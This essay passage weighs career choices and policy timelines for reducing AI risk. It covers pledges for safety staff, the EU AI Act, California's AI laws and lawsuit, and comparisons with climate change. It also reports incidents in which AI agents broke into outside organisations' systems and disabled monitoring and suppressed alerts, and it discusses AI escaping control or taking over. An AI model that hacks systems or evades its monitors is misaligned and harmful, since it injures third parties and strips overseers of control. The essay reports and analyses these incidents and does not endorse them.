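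Some companies have also limited what people can say after they leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements that stopped them from criticising it or revealing that the agreements existed. Anthropic once had similar secret agreements, which Carlsmith calls bad, though it no longer enforces them. Before he joined, he and Anthropic agreed that he would need approval to write about his work there but could write freely on other subjects as long as he spoke only for himself. He recognises that social pressure, confidential information and lack of time could still limit what he publishes. If he can't write roughly as much as he wants, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave.

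A respected hire also makes the company look more trustworthy. Ellen argues that a reputation for safety helps companies recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and sell products. Carlsmith tried to limit this effect by writing in a public post that a wiser world would not let any of the companies aiming at superintelligence, including Anthropic, build it. That probably helps with people who read the post, but many more will hear only that he joined.

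The damage to other institutions may take longer to appear. A commenter on *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context* argued that encouraging ethically motivated people to join companies had weakened academia as an independent critic and adviser to governments. Carlsmith admits that he is adding to the concentration of safety talent at Anthropic, but thinks the opportunity there is worth it in his case. The loss to universities could be large if AI arrives in twenty years, but if it arrives in two, they would have had little time to benefit from those people.

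### The pledge for safety staff

In 2026, a safety researcher who had spent five years at OpenAI proposed a pledge for safety staff at AI companies. Signatories would not work on capabilities, and would take on a project only after judging that it did more good than harm, even if the company called it safety work. They would also resist the temptation of easier promotion and regularly discuss their plans with safety researchers outside the frontier companies. The researcher said these rules would have excluded improving RLHF or working on the documents that set out how models should behave, which is the job Carlsmith took.

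One critic thought the pledge was too weak and said safety staff should quit, because they help the company build more capable AI whatever they work on. A second person replied that when one of them quits, the replacement would be slightly less competent and much less worried, so hardly anything changes except that the company becomes less aware of the risks. This person also argued that if many had quit earlier, the companies would have disclosed less about the incidents in which AI agents went out of control, and a pause would now be less likely.

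The first critic answered that this was the wrong comparison, because someone who leaves can put the same effort into opposing the company. The critic thought Kokotajlo had done more good by quitting OpenAI than he could have by staying. The critic also wanted talented people to feel ashamed of building AI, as part of a broad public push that would include regulation. The other side replied that if only worried researchers left, AI development might slow by 1 percent while awareness of the danger within the field might fall by 10 percent.

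These arguments depend on different amounts of time. A company can lose a worried employee's influence within months, and soon after that it might have an incident that it would otherwise have disclosed. A 1 percent slowdown gains only about a week if AI is two years away, or about five weeks if it is ten. A norm against joining AI companies could do much more, but only once enough people share it, which would probably take years. The argument about awareness is therefore stronger for most staff on a short timeline.

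Opposition can sometimes work without a new norm, though. Kokotajlo's group published *AI 2027* about a year after he left OpenAI, and Coxon's resignation drew attention within a day. Even if timelines are short, an employee with a large public following and little influence inside the company might do more good by leaving, while someone who runs important tests but has no following might do more by staying.

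A conditional pledge could avoid some of the drawbacks of quitting individually. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes that staff promise to stop capabilities work for a set number of months once enough people at every frontier company have signed. They could take leave, or keep working but accept only safety projects, so the companies wouldn't have to lose their most worried employees. The plan could work quickly if enough people signed, but a company where few signed could carry on almost as before.

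### Conditions for refusing or leaving

Todd warns that people's standards can slip gradually, and suggests making a written commitment to friends who will tell them when that happens. The commitment should name events that those friends could recognise. "I'll leave if the company becomes irresponsible" is too vague, because an employee whose views have shifted can always find a reason to think the company is still responsible.

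Before accepting, a candidate could refuse any role whose main product is a more capable or more marketable model, whatever the team is called. They could also refuse if the contract would stop them from criticising the company after they left, or if they couldn't afford several months without its salary. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting other roles to people who applied for jobs reducing catastrophic risk, so the candidate should recheck these conditions if the offer changes.

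An employee's conditions for leaving could include a manager moving them to product work for more than three months, the company using a new model internally without the tests it promised, or executives blocking a safety finding that contains no dangerous or confidential details. Some events might call for a formal objection first, with a deadline for the company's response. If timelines are short, the employee should review the conditions every few months, since an annual review might come too late. They should also keep enough savings and outside contacts to start other work soon after resigning.

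## How long laws, norms and movements take

Most of the calculations so far have assumed a law that takes effect in January 2033, about six years from now. Some AI laws have taken much less time than that, and some have taken more. California's main law on frontier AI took effect a year after a state senator introduced it. The European Union took more than five years to go from proposing its AI Act to enforcing it, and some of the Act's duties still haven't started.

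### The EU AI Act

The AI Act sets stricter rules for uses of AI that could do more harm. It bans a few practices and puts detailed duties on "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications. It also has separate rules for general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT. The dates below come from the Council of the EU's *Timeline* and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*:

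| Stage | Date | Time since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| EU leaders ask for a definition of high-risk AI | October 2020 | 6 months before |
| Commission proposes the Act | April 2021 | – |
| Council and Parliament reach a deal | December 2023 | 2 years 7 months |
| Council gives final approval | May 2024 | 3 years 1 month |
| Act enters into force | August 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
| First bans apply | February 2025 | 3 years 9 months |
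| Duties for general-purpose models apply | August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
| Enforcement begins | August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems apply | December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| Duties for high-risk AI inside other products apply | August 2028 | 7 years 3 months |

Passing the Act took three years, less than half the wait for its slowest duties to take effect. An adviser who counts only the time to the final vote will badly underestimate how long a law takes to work.

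The rules on general-purpose models, which matter most for frontier AI, took less time. The 2021 proposal contained nothing on these models, and lawmakers added the rules during the negotiations. Someone who began working on them in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, would have seen the duties take effect in under three years and enforcement begin in under four.

A more recent ban took even less time. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that mainly postponed the high-risk duties. The Council and Parliament added a ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, about a year after the Commission's proposal. Adding a clause to a bill that is already moving can therefore be several times faster than starting a new one, but the clause has to fit the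 bill and lawmakers have to want it.

A duty can also apply for some time before anyone can enforce it. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the EU's rules on general-purpose models had applied for almost a year, but the Commission's AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August.

The office used that power within weeks. It sent its first formal requests for information to model developers in late August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that some requests concerned security and outside testing, while others, sent to more than 30 companies, concerned copyright and training data. The requests, which come before any formal proceedings, went out five years and four months after the proposal.

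In July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*. By October, the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports.

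Some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official, quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, said the EU would not apply the rules during testing but would apply them once a model escaped and affected the EU market. A court may have to decide. The gap is serious for people with short timelines, because a company might fully automate its AI research with models it hasn't put on the market.

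### California's two bills and its lawsuit

State senator Scott Wiener introduced both of California's main frontier AI bills. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to hire outside auditors and be able to shut those models down, and it would have let the state's Attorney General sue over serious harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and set up a group of experts, who published recommendations in June 2025. Wiener used those recommendations to write the main duties in SB 53. That law requires developers to have safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who report dangers.

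| Stage | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | February 2024 | January 2025 |
| Main duties on developers written | By February 2024 | July 2025 |
| Passed by the legislature | August 2024 | September 2025 |
| Governor's decision | Vetoed, September 2024 | Signed, September 2025 |
| In effect | Never | January 2026 |

California had a law in effect 23 months after the first bill, SB 1047, was introduced, even though that bill was vetoed. The law was weaker than the one Wiener had first wanted, so part of that speed came from compromise. The work on SB 1047 still helped, since the veto led directly to the expert group.

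The state then acted even faster without a new law. On 16 November 2026, less than four months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company. In his office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), Bonta accuses OpenAI of knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the suit alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law. California has had general laws like these for decades.

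The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. A ruling could take years, but the suit already gives OpenAI a reason to tighten its testing.

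Bonta also cites OpenAI's own disclosures, including an October report that agents it used internally had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. It would have been much harder for the state to learn this if nobody at the company had looked for it, so good safety work inside a company can speed up legal action from outside.

### Norms and movements

Norms can form quickly in a small profession. In July 1974, a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to pause some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Scientists agreed on safety principles at a conference in Asilomar, California, the following February, and the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in June 1976, less than two years after the call for a pause. The process was helped by the fact that relatively few laboratories did this work and many of them depended on the same funder.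 Frontier AI has even fewer developers, which is one reason OpenAI and Google DeepMind could adopt safety policies like Anthropic's within months.

Social movements can take anywhere from a few years to many decades to change the law. American campaigners for women's right to vote held their first convention in 1848 and won a constitutional amendment in 1920. Mothers Against Drunk Driving began in 1980, and by 1984 Congress had passed a law that pushed states to raise the drinking age to 21. The second campaign asked for a much narrower change and met less resistance. Both are famous successes, so they are poor evidence of how often movements succeed.

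Building a movement is one of several kinds of work that Ord thinks can pay off very well, but only after some years. The others include:

- founding a research field, an organisation or a company
- foundational research, or a book
- completing a PhD or making a major career change
- rising through a large organisation or a government
- training promising students in AI safety or governance

Ord accepts that quicker options would beat most of these slower ones if only the next three years counted. The slower ones can have more impact later, in large part because they grow. For example, he says the people who joined Giving What We Can have had thousands of times as much impact as he would have had by giving alone.

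But Giving What We Can has taken 17 years to reach its present size, and the field of AI governance about 10, so neither shows how much a similar project could achieve in five years. Ord also chose these examples because they worked. A fair estimate would include movements and fields that failed to grow.

In an online discussion of career plans, someone working on a new AI guide for 80,000 Hours suggested that people can get about ten times as much leverage by investing in career capital, organisations or movements. This figure can be tested against the earlier thresholds for work that pays off in January 2033. With extra weight on scenarios where AI arrives first, those were about 2.3 on Ord's forecast, 6 on Kokotajlo's March figures and 10 on his November ones.

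A tenfold gain would exceed or roughly match all of these. But the gain has to be averaged over all projects, including those that fail. If one project in three achieves the tenfold gain and the others achieve nothing, the average gain is 3.3 times. That is enough under Ord's forecast but well short of what is needed under either of Kokotajlo's.

The same reasoning helps to explain Ord's guess that a plan needing five to ten years remains someone's best option about half the time. He thinks a person's best option is fairly often several times better than their second best. If we interpolate linearly between the figures in his forecast, a plan of that length has to be only about 1.25 to 1.7 times as good as an immediate one to be the better choice. On Kokotajlo's March figures, it has to be roughly two to four times as good. If Kokotajlo is right, slow plans would therefore remain the best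 option less often, perhaps well under half the time.

Slow projects may also do some good before they finish. An organiser with PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, complained that some people abandon plans that culminate in 2029 as if nothing would happen before then. Protests attract attention while they are still small. A PhD student has flexible hours and some authority as a researcher, which can help them organise other students from the first year. If such early benefits are real, they strengthen the case for slow work on short timelines, though a doctorate spent entirely in a laboratory may have very few.

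### Policy windows

A movement may take years to build, but lawmakers sometimes adopt its proposals within weeks. This can happen during a policy window, a short period, often after a shock, when a previously blocked measure can pass. The USA PATRIOT Act became law 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and it included powers that officials had wanted for years.

In August 2026, one writer on AI policy careers argued that people should plan around windows like this. The writer expects most of a person's impact to come in a few critical periods that nobody can reliably predict. Conventional career advice instead assumes that impact builds steadily over 30 years or more, so it makes sense to spend the first few years on credentials. The writer's example is March 2020, when governments suddenly had to respond to COVID-19. Some of the people who mattered most had spent years on pandemic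 plans, while others had no special preparation but were in the right place and reacted quickly.

The advice is to do steady preparatory work while staying free enough to drop it when a crisis comes. The writer guessed that AI could fully automate AI research in around four years, and gave about a 10 percent chance of this happening within one year. On that view, a six-year PhD looks like a poor choice, but a year may be enough to become useful. The writer has seen several people in policy go from knowing very little to being leading experts in a niche in about 12 months.

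Those examples may be unrepresentative, because people who prepared for an opportunity that never came are harder to notice. The COVID comparison also doesn't show that preparation is optional, because someone who is well placed in a crisis may still depend on a plan that other people spent years writing.

Windows also aren't all unpredictable. Nobody outside OpenAI could have put the Hugging Face attack in a diary, but everyone knew when the US midterm elections would be. At the start of December 2026, the main openings had produced the following:

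| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Enacted; enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU ban on AI-made sexual images without consent | Enacted; in effect since 2 December 2026 |
| EU duties for high-risk systems | Enacted; postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | Enacted; in effect since January 2026 |
| California's suit against OpenAI | Filed in November 2026 |
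| Schatz–Warner AI bill in the US Senate | Introduced in September 2026 |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed in November 2026 |

Most of the binding rules in this table predate the summer's incidents. The incidents have led to questions, a lawsuit and proposals, but it's too early to say whether they will lead to new federal law. Their fastest effect was on governments' use of powers they already had or were about to gain.

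Congress can be slow to pass laws even when conditions are favorable. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September that would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and set civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January, the bill will expire and supporters will have to reintroduce it.

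Democrats won both houses in the November midterms, which should improve the prospects for such bills. But Donald Trump remains president until January 2029, so the bills will need his signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. An adviser who wants to use this opportunity can start now, since the new Congress will need bills in its first months, but should still plan for the possibility that nothing passes until 2029.

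The Manchester Compact is at an earlier stage. On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to pursue the agreement during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. The presidency gives treaty specialists a deadline, which most treaty work lacks. Even if leaders sign an agreement in 2027, its effect will depend on whether governments put it into law or companies change what they do.

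### How rushed rules fail

When a policy window opens, people with a finished proposal have an advantage, but governments are also tempted to adopt rules that won't last. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Neither issuing nor canceling the order required Congress, and Trump canceled it on his first day back in office, less than 15 months later. Someone who spent a year working on that order achieved much less than they would have with a law containing the same provisions, if Congress would have passed one.

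Weak penalties are another danger. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, very little for companies that raise tens of billions. Publishing a safety plan may still be useful, because outsiders can check whether the company follows it. The Schatz–Warner penalty would reach about $91 million if a single violation continued for a year, but only if regulators caught the company and courts ruled against it.

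The EU's high-risk duties were delayed for a different reason. Lawmakers had described the results they wanted in broad terms and left the details to technical standards, which weren't ready. In TechTarget's *EU AI Act compliance deadline is here*, the lawyer Andreas Splittgerber says companies needed those standards to know exactly how to comply. The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties would have begun. A standards specialist who finished earlier might have done more than another lobbyist to bring those duties into effect.

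A delay can also permanently weaken a law by giving companies more time to release systems that may never have to comply. In *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, Soares (2026) notes that most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin won't have to comply unless their makers change them significantly. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, gives the example of a hiring system released before December 2027, which could stay exempt indefinitely.

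Campaigners blame industry influence for the delay. Soares cites an analysis by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which found that 69 percent of the Commission's meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16 percent with non-governmental organisations. These figures measure access and don't establish who changed the law. The missing standards were a real problem whatever the lobbyists wanted. By contrast, Raposo (2026) complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of companies and that the Omnibus mostly just gave Brussels more time.

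The Omnibus kept the duties on general-purpose models on schedule, so it was less of a defeat for frontier AI regulation than it may sound. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the AI Office also gained stronger powers over some systems built on those models, including inspections and repeated fines of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover. For catastrophic risk, whether the office uses those powers probably matters more than the delay for hiring software.

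Regulators can also become dependent on an industry without any lobbying. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. That money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. This dependence didn't stop California from suing OpenAI, but a future governor might hesitate to approve rules that could drive either company away.

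One response is to wait until a problem is clear before making rules. Dean Ball, a former White House staffer, told Robert Wiblin that democratic governments are more or less meant to react to public impulses. He thinks imposing a speculative forecast on millions of people requires more confidence than acting on it privately. He makes exceptions for well-defined threats and for measures that help in almost any future, such as transparency requirements and whistleblower protections.

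Ball's exceptions are a good guide to what to prepare for a policy window. One of them is accident reporting, which lawmakers can understand quickly. But waiting is a poor plan when a disaster would leave nobody able to react. For such risks, people have to draft the rules, find sponsors and test the technical requirements before most voters see the need.

### Estimating the lead time of a project

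It helps to start a lead-time estimate by identifying the first real effect, meaning the first time someone outside the project acts differently because of it. For a law, this could be a company changing its tests before the duties begin, or the first fine years later. For a movement organiser, it might be the first politician who changes position. People often use a date that is easier to identify, such as when a bill passes or a report comes out, so their estimates are too short.

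Next, the planner should list everyone who has to agree and find a few similar projects, including at least one that failed. SB 53 alone suggests that a state law takes 12 months from introduction to taking effect. Including SB 1047, which failed, raises the estimate to about two years to allow for a second attempt. The EU Act is a better comparison for a large new regulator with many duties, and suggests five years to enforcement.

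Suppose someone new to policy starts in January 2027 and spends a year learning the subject and earning lawmakers' trust. They then help with a state bill introduced in January 2028. If it moves as fast as SB 53, it takes effect in January 2029. If the governor vetoes it and a second bill succeeds the next year, the law takes effect in January 2030. A law proposed in January 2028 that moved at the EU's pace would be enforced from about April 2033.

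The forecasts, with straight lines between the available points, give these chances of arriving before the milestone:

| Law takes effect | Kokotajlo, March 2026 | Ord, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| State law, first attempt: January 2029 | 72% | about 90% |
| State law, second attempt: January 2030 | about 63% | about 86% |
| Law at the EU's pace: April 2033 | about 36% | about 69% |

On Kokotajlo's March figures, switching legislatures changes the odds of being in time as much as switching forecasters does. The quick state law is as likely to be in time as a company safeguard started in the same month. On his November forecast, even the first attempt would have less than a 50% chance of being in time.

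These figures assume the bill passes. The planner would need to multiply by the chance of passage separately and allow for how much the law would weaken along the way. A state law may also reach fewer companies than a federal one, or Congress may override it, so being earlier doesn't by itself make it the better project.

An organiser can make a similar estimate from a movement's growth. A group of 50 people that needs 10,000 supporters will take under eight years if it doubles every year, and about 29 years if it grows by 20 percent a year. The organiser should use the growth rate of the past year or two, because the members of almost every new movement hope it will grow faster than it has so far. If the slower rate is more realistic, the organiser could look for a goal that needs only a few hundred people, such as changing a professional code or persuading one legislator to sponsor a bill.

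Finally, the planner should look for fixed dates that could speed up the work, such as an election or a scheduled review of a law. They should also decide in advance what would show that their estimate was wrong. For example, the newcomer in the state legislature might expect to have a sponsor by the end of 2027. If no legislator has agreed to sponsor the bill by then, the law will probably come at least a year later than planned, and the newcomer should redo the estimate before spending another year on the bill.

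## Testing the comparison with emissions

A law that comes a year late may lose very little of its value or all of it, depending on how the harm builds up. Harm from greenhouse gas emissions builds up slowly, so a law that cuts them is still worth passing decades after the first warnings. People often compare AI with emissions when arguing about jobs at AI companies or how to regulate those companies. If the comparison holds, slow work on laws and norms is worth much more than short timelines would suggest.

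### Four uses of the comparison

Some people compare working at an AI company to working at an oil company. One of them, a reader of 80,000 Hours' review of frontier companies, wanted people to pressure the companies from outside instead. In *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines Exxon and Greenpeace as parts of one friendly community whose members go to the same parties. He thinks AI developers and AI safety researchers already live like this. Another writer described an environmental manager at BP who cleans up after spills and watches for excess emissions. The work protects people near the site, but it also improves BP's reputation and may soften the rules BP faces. A reader of *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* drew a narrower lesson from ExxonMobil, that people should treat an AI company's statements as public relations.

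Carbon offsets came up in the 2026 argument about a pledge for safety staff. One participant suggested that employees donate to AI safety to make up for whatever they contribute to AI progress.

In the same argument, a critic of the companies wanted society to turn against AI as it had turned against nuclear power. Alexander also cites US restrictions on nuclear power and the EU's ban on genetically modified crops as rules that effectively stopped an industry.

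The most hopeful comparison is with solar power. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, an essay from spring 2023, notes that solar panels cost about 400 times as much in 1975. Climate change looked overwhelming then, and decades of work on technology, public opinion and policy made it manageable. The essay recommends a similar "long game" for AI: building organisations and political relationships now so that society can adopt technical solutions as they appear.

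The nuclear and solar comparisons depend much more on how many years remain than the oil and offset comparisons do, because they are about how a whole society changes rather than what one person may do.

### Why every tonne counts

The world warms roughly in proportion to all the carbon dioxide that people have ever emitted. In 2021 the IPCC, the United Nations panel that assesses climate science, gave a best estimate of 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C:

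warming ≈ 0.45°C × total emissions ÷ 1,000 billion tonnes.

People emitted about 2,390 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 1850 to 2019, which gives about 1.1°C of warming. WCRP, an international climate research programme, is preparing a new estimate for the panel's next round of reports, but the 2021 figure is still current.

A tonne therefore adds about the same warming wherever and whenever someone emits it. The world emits roughly 40 billion tonnes a year, so stopping a year late would add about 0.02°C of warming. That is a loss, but nearly all the benefit of stopping remains. The climate scientist Ed Hawkins, quoted in Carbon Brief's *In-depth Q&A*, said the consequences get worse "for every bit of warming". The damage may also grow faster than the temperature, so that the third degree does more harm than the second. Late cuts would then be even more valuable, because they would prevent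 the most harmful warming.

Climate change is largely a gradual problem. The harm builds up in small additions, so late action still prevents much of it. In a threshold problem, the main harm comes with one event, and acting afterward prevents little. The reader who compared AI companies to oil companies also gave a threshold example, in which the physicist Hans Bethe calculated a 10 percent chance that the first atomic bomb test would ignite the atmosphere. (The real calculations found this practically impossible.) A rule against such tests would have been extremely valuable even the day before the explosion, but worthless once it had happened.

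### A rule that takes effect in 2033

Suppose a rule takes effect in January 2033, about six years from now, and completely prevents some harm from then on. If the harm would otherwise be spread evenly over the next 50 years, 44 of those years remain when the rule starts, so it prevents 88 percent of the harm.

If the harm comes as a single event, the rule prevents all of it or none. If that event happens when AI matches top experts, the rule has a 37 percent chance of being in time, based on Kokotajlo's March forecast. If it happens when AI becomes transformative, the rule has about a 70 percent chance, based on Ord's broader forecast.

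| How the harm arrives | Expected share prevented if the rule starts in January 2033 | If it starts in January 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly over 50 years | 88% | 84% |
| One event, on Kokotajlo's March forecast | 37% | about 30% |
| One event, on Ord's forecast | about 70% | a little over 60% |

The two-year delay reduces the rule's value by less than a twentieth if the harm is gradual. If the harm is a single event, the delay reduces the rule's value by almost a fifth under Kokotajlo's forecast and about an eighth under Ord's.

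Kokotajlo's 37 percent is probably out of date. In the spring, the AI Futures Project moved its median dates for AI that matches top experts about 1.5 years earlier, and under his November forecast the rule has at most a 25 percent chance. But neither milestone is itself a catastrophe, so a late rule could still have some value.

Spreading the harm evenly over 50 years is also a simplification. If the yearly harm grows by 5 percent a year, about 97 percent of it is still to come in 2033. Many of AI's everyday harms will probably grow like this as more people use it, although companies that have built a business around a harmful practice will fight harder to keep it.

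Most people who worry about AI expect both kinds of harm. On Kokotajlo's March forecast, someone equally concerned about both would expect the 2033 rule to prevent about 63 percent of the total harm. That figure is somewhat too high, because a takeover would also end the rule's effect on the gradual harms. Still, the kind of harm someone expects can matter more than whether they use Kokotajlo's forecast or Ord's.

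### Tipping points and slow AI harms

Climate change has thresholds too. The IPCC can't rule out abrupt changes such as much faster Antarctic melting or forest dieback, and it finds that they become more likely as the world warms. Dahlgren's *Is AI safety the new climate change?* points out that the AI safety and climate debates both centre on a point of no return. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* treats temperature targets such as 1.5°C as useful slogans, because no known temperature separates safety from disaster. It accepts only one threshold for AI, the point at which a system could escape human control, but adds that nobody knows where that point is.

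When nobody knows where a threshold is, each step towards it adds a little risk. Suppose an ice sheet will collapse at a level of warming that is equally likely to be anywhere from 1.5 to 4°C. Each tenth of a degree in that range then adds 4 percentage points to the chance of collapse, so the risk grows gradually even though the collapse is sudden. Each increase in AI capability may add risk in the same way.

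This supports the moral comparison with oil, because an employee who speeds AI up does some expected harm long before any disaster. It is a much weaker argument for slow laws. Cutting emissions after one ice sheet collapses still limits further warming and may save the others, but if AI takes over, nobody will be left who can pass or enforce the law. Climate thresholds also tend to leave more time to act. For example, the IPCC has medium confidence that the Atlantic Ocean's main system of currents will not collapse abruptly before 2100.

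Some AI harms are gradual. The EU's ban on nonconsensual AI-made sexual images would have protected more people if it had come a year earlier, but it still protects people from future harm. A law on AI-driven job loss could help later workers even if it came too late for the first ones. Repeated security incidents are similar if each is small enough to recover from, since a reporting rule adopted after the tenth could help prevent the eleventh.

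Loss of human influence is harder to classify. Governments and companies might hand decisions to AI one at a time, and at first they could reverse any one of them. After enough of these handovers, few people might know how to run the institutions without AI, and those who wanted to take back control might no longer have the power. A rule passed in 2033 could preserve much of the influence people still had, but the longer it was delayed, the more dependence it would have to overcome. People worried mainly about this risk have a better reason to do slow work than people worried about a sudden takeover in 2028.

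### Reversibility, actors and substitutes

The chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), are another useful comparison. Manufacturers sold them for use in refrigerators and spray cans. Governments agreed on limits for them far faster than they did for carbon dioxide.

| | Carbon dioxide | CFCs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery | Warming roughly stops at net zero, but seas rise for centuries | The ozone layer recovers over decades | Possible after many incidents, but probably not after a takeover |
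| Who must change | Nearly every country and business | A few dozen manufacturers and their customers | A few leading developers, and rivals that could catch up |
| Substitutes | Solar and wind power, now often cheaper | Other chemicals, available within years | Less capable or more specialised AI, which gives up some of the benefits |

An irreversible harm can still be gradual. The IPCC projects, with low confidence, that seas will rise 2 to 3 metres over the next 2,000 years if warming stops at 1.5°C, and 19 to 22 metres if it reaches 5°C. Nobody alive could reverse that rise, but people can still limit it. Late action on an AI takeover is much less valuable than late action on emissions because most of the harm could come at once.

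The small number of frontier developers makes AI look more like CFCs than carbon dioxide. A regulator can write rules for three companies much more easily than for every farm, factory and car. But Alexander thinks the biggest problem is China, where American rules don't apply and the government regards leadership in AI as a matter of national security. An agreement would need to include at least the United States and China, and each might suspect the other of continuing in secret.

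AI compares least favorably with emissions when it comes to substitutes. Solar power spread partly because it became cheaper than coal, so even buyers who didn't care about the climate wanted it. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* argues that safe AI will probably never have the same economic advantage over unsafe AI, and suggests that limits on nuclear weapons might be a better model. It also predicts that safety measures will cost a trivial amount compared with rebuilding the world's energy system. That seems right for tests and security, but a long slowdown could cost much more, because everyone would have to wait for the benefits of better AI.

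### What one person's refusal achieves

Cancelling a flight may save a tonne of carbon dioxide, but postponing it for a year achieves almost nothing, because the tonne does about the same harm a year later. With AI, delay can be most of the benefit. If a company reaches a dangerous level of capability a year later, everyone else gets another year to prepare.

A person who refuses an AI job should therefore measure the effect in time gained. For most employees the gain is very small, perhaps hours or days, even before accounting for whoever takes the job instead.

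Alexander worries that a campaign to shame AI companies could also change who builds superintelligence first. It would most hurt the companies whose staff care about the criticism, which in his view were DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He asks readers to choose between OpenAI building superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 and China in 2048. The dates are made up, and he accepts that a delay of 30 years might change the answer.

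If a year of research lowers the risk of catastrophe by about one percentage point, as in the guess quoted earlier, the four extra years in his example would lower it by about four points. If Facebook were five points more likely than OpenAI to cause a catastrophe, the delay wouldn't be worth it. Oil has no close equivalent, because nobody gains decisive power by being the first to burn it. If a careful oil company stops drilling, its rivals may sell more, but the effect on the climate doesn't depend on which company sells the oil.

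This argument is weaker against someone who quietly declines a job than against a large public campaign, because one refusal is very unlikely to change which company leads. It also assumes that the companies that care about criticism are substantially safer, but even before ChatGPT was released, Alexander suspected that Anthropic would eventually drift from its original purpose.

### Whether an employee can offset the harm

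A carbon offset can work because one tonne of emissions is interchangeable with another. If a passenger causes one tonne of emissions and pays someone to permanently remove another, the climate ends up about the same. Many offsets fail in practice because the project would have gone ahead anyway or its forest later burns, but people can at least say what would count as success.

AI has no such unit, and the participants in the pledge argument gave very different figures. One guessed that the average employee would have to donate about as much as they earned. On that guess, a unit of safety work does about 20 times as much good as a unit of capabilities work does harm, but money buys safety work inefficiently.

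The person who proposed the donations thought 10 percent might be enough. They estimated that the world spends about 1,000 times as much on capabilities as on safety, and hoped a universal pledge would bring the ratio down to 10 to 1. But employees can give away only their own pay, and AI companies also spend heavily on chips. If pay makes up a tenth of spending, donating 10 percent of it would bring the ratio down only to about 90 to 1.

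Others rejected the idea altogether. One replied that nothing could offset building something that ends the world. Another pointed out that someone who works at a lab to improve safety and then donates to people who share their ideas may repeat their own mistake. Someone else suggested that employees give everything they earn above about $100,000 to a random ineffective charity. This wouldn't compensate anyone, but it would remove much of the financial reason to do whatever the company asks.

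Short timelines make offsets worse still. A carbon offset that removes a tonne in 2032 can cancel most of the harm of a tonne emitted in 2027. Suppose an employee of an AI company funds a safety project in 2027 to offset the harm from their job, and the project produces its results in January 2032. On Kokotajlo's March forecast, the results have about a 46 percent chance of arriving before AI matches top experts, so results that arrive in time would have to do more than twice as much good as the employee did harm. On Ord's forecast, 1.3 times as much would be enough. Donations can still do a lot of good, but they are a weak justification for taking a job that would otherwise be wrong.

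### Turning society against a technology

Nuclear power shows that a rich country can largely stop building something useful. US utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, and ordered no more for about three decades. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island strengthened public opposition, but many cancellations came before it, when demand for electricity was growing more slowly than utilities expected and reactors were becoming more expensive.

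Regulation may explain part of nuclear power's cost. AI Impacts' *Nuclear power* reports that construction costs have risen in most countries since 1970, with South Korea an exception. It also gives one estimate that nuclear power would cost $30 to $40 per megawatt-hour under better regulation. If that is right, opponents can stop a technology without a ban by making it slow and expensive.

But opposition in one country didn't stop others from building reactors. France built about 50 in the 15 years or so after 1974. The United States used coal and gas in place of much of the nuclear power it never built, so the backlash probably increased emissions. A country that turned against AI might similarly lose influence over it while development continued elsewhere.

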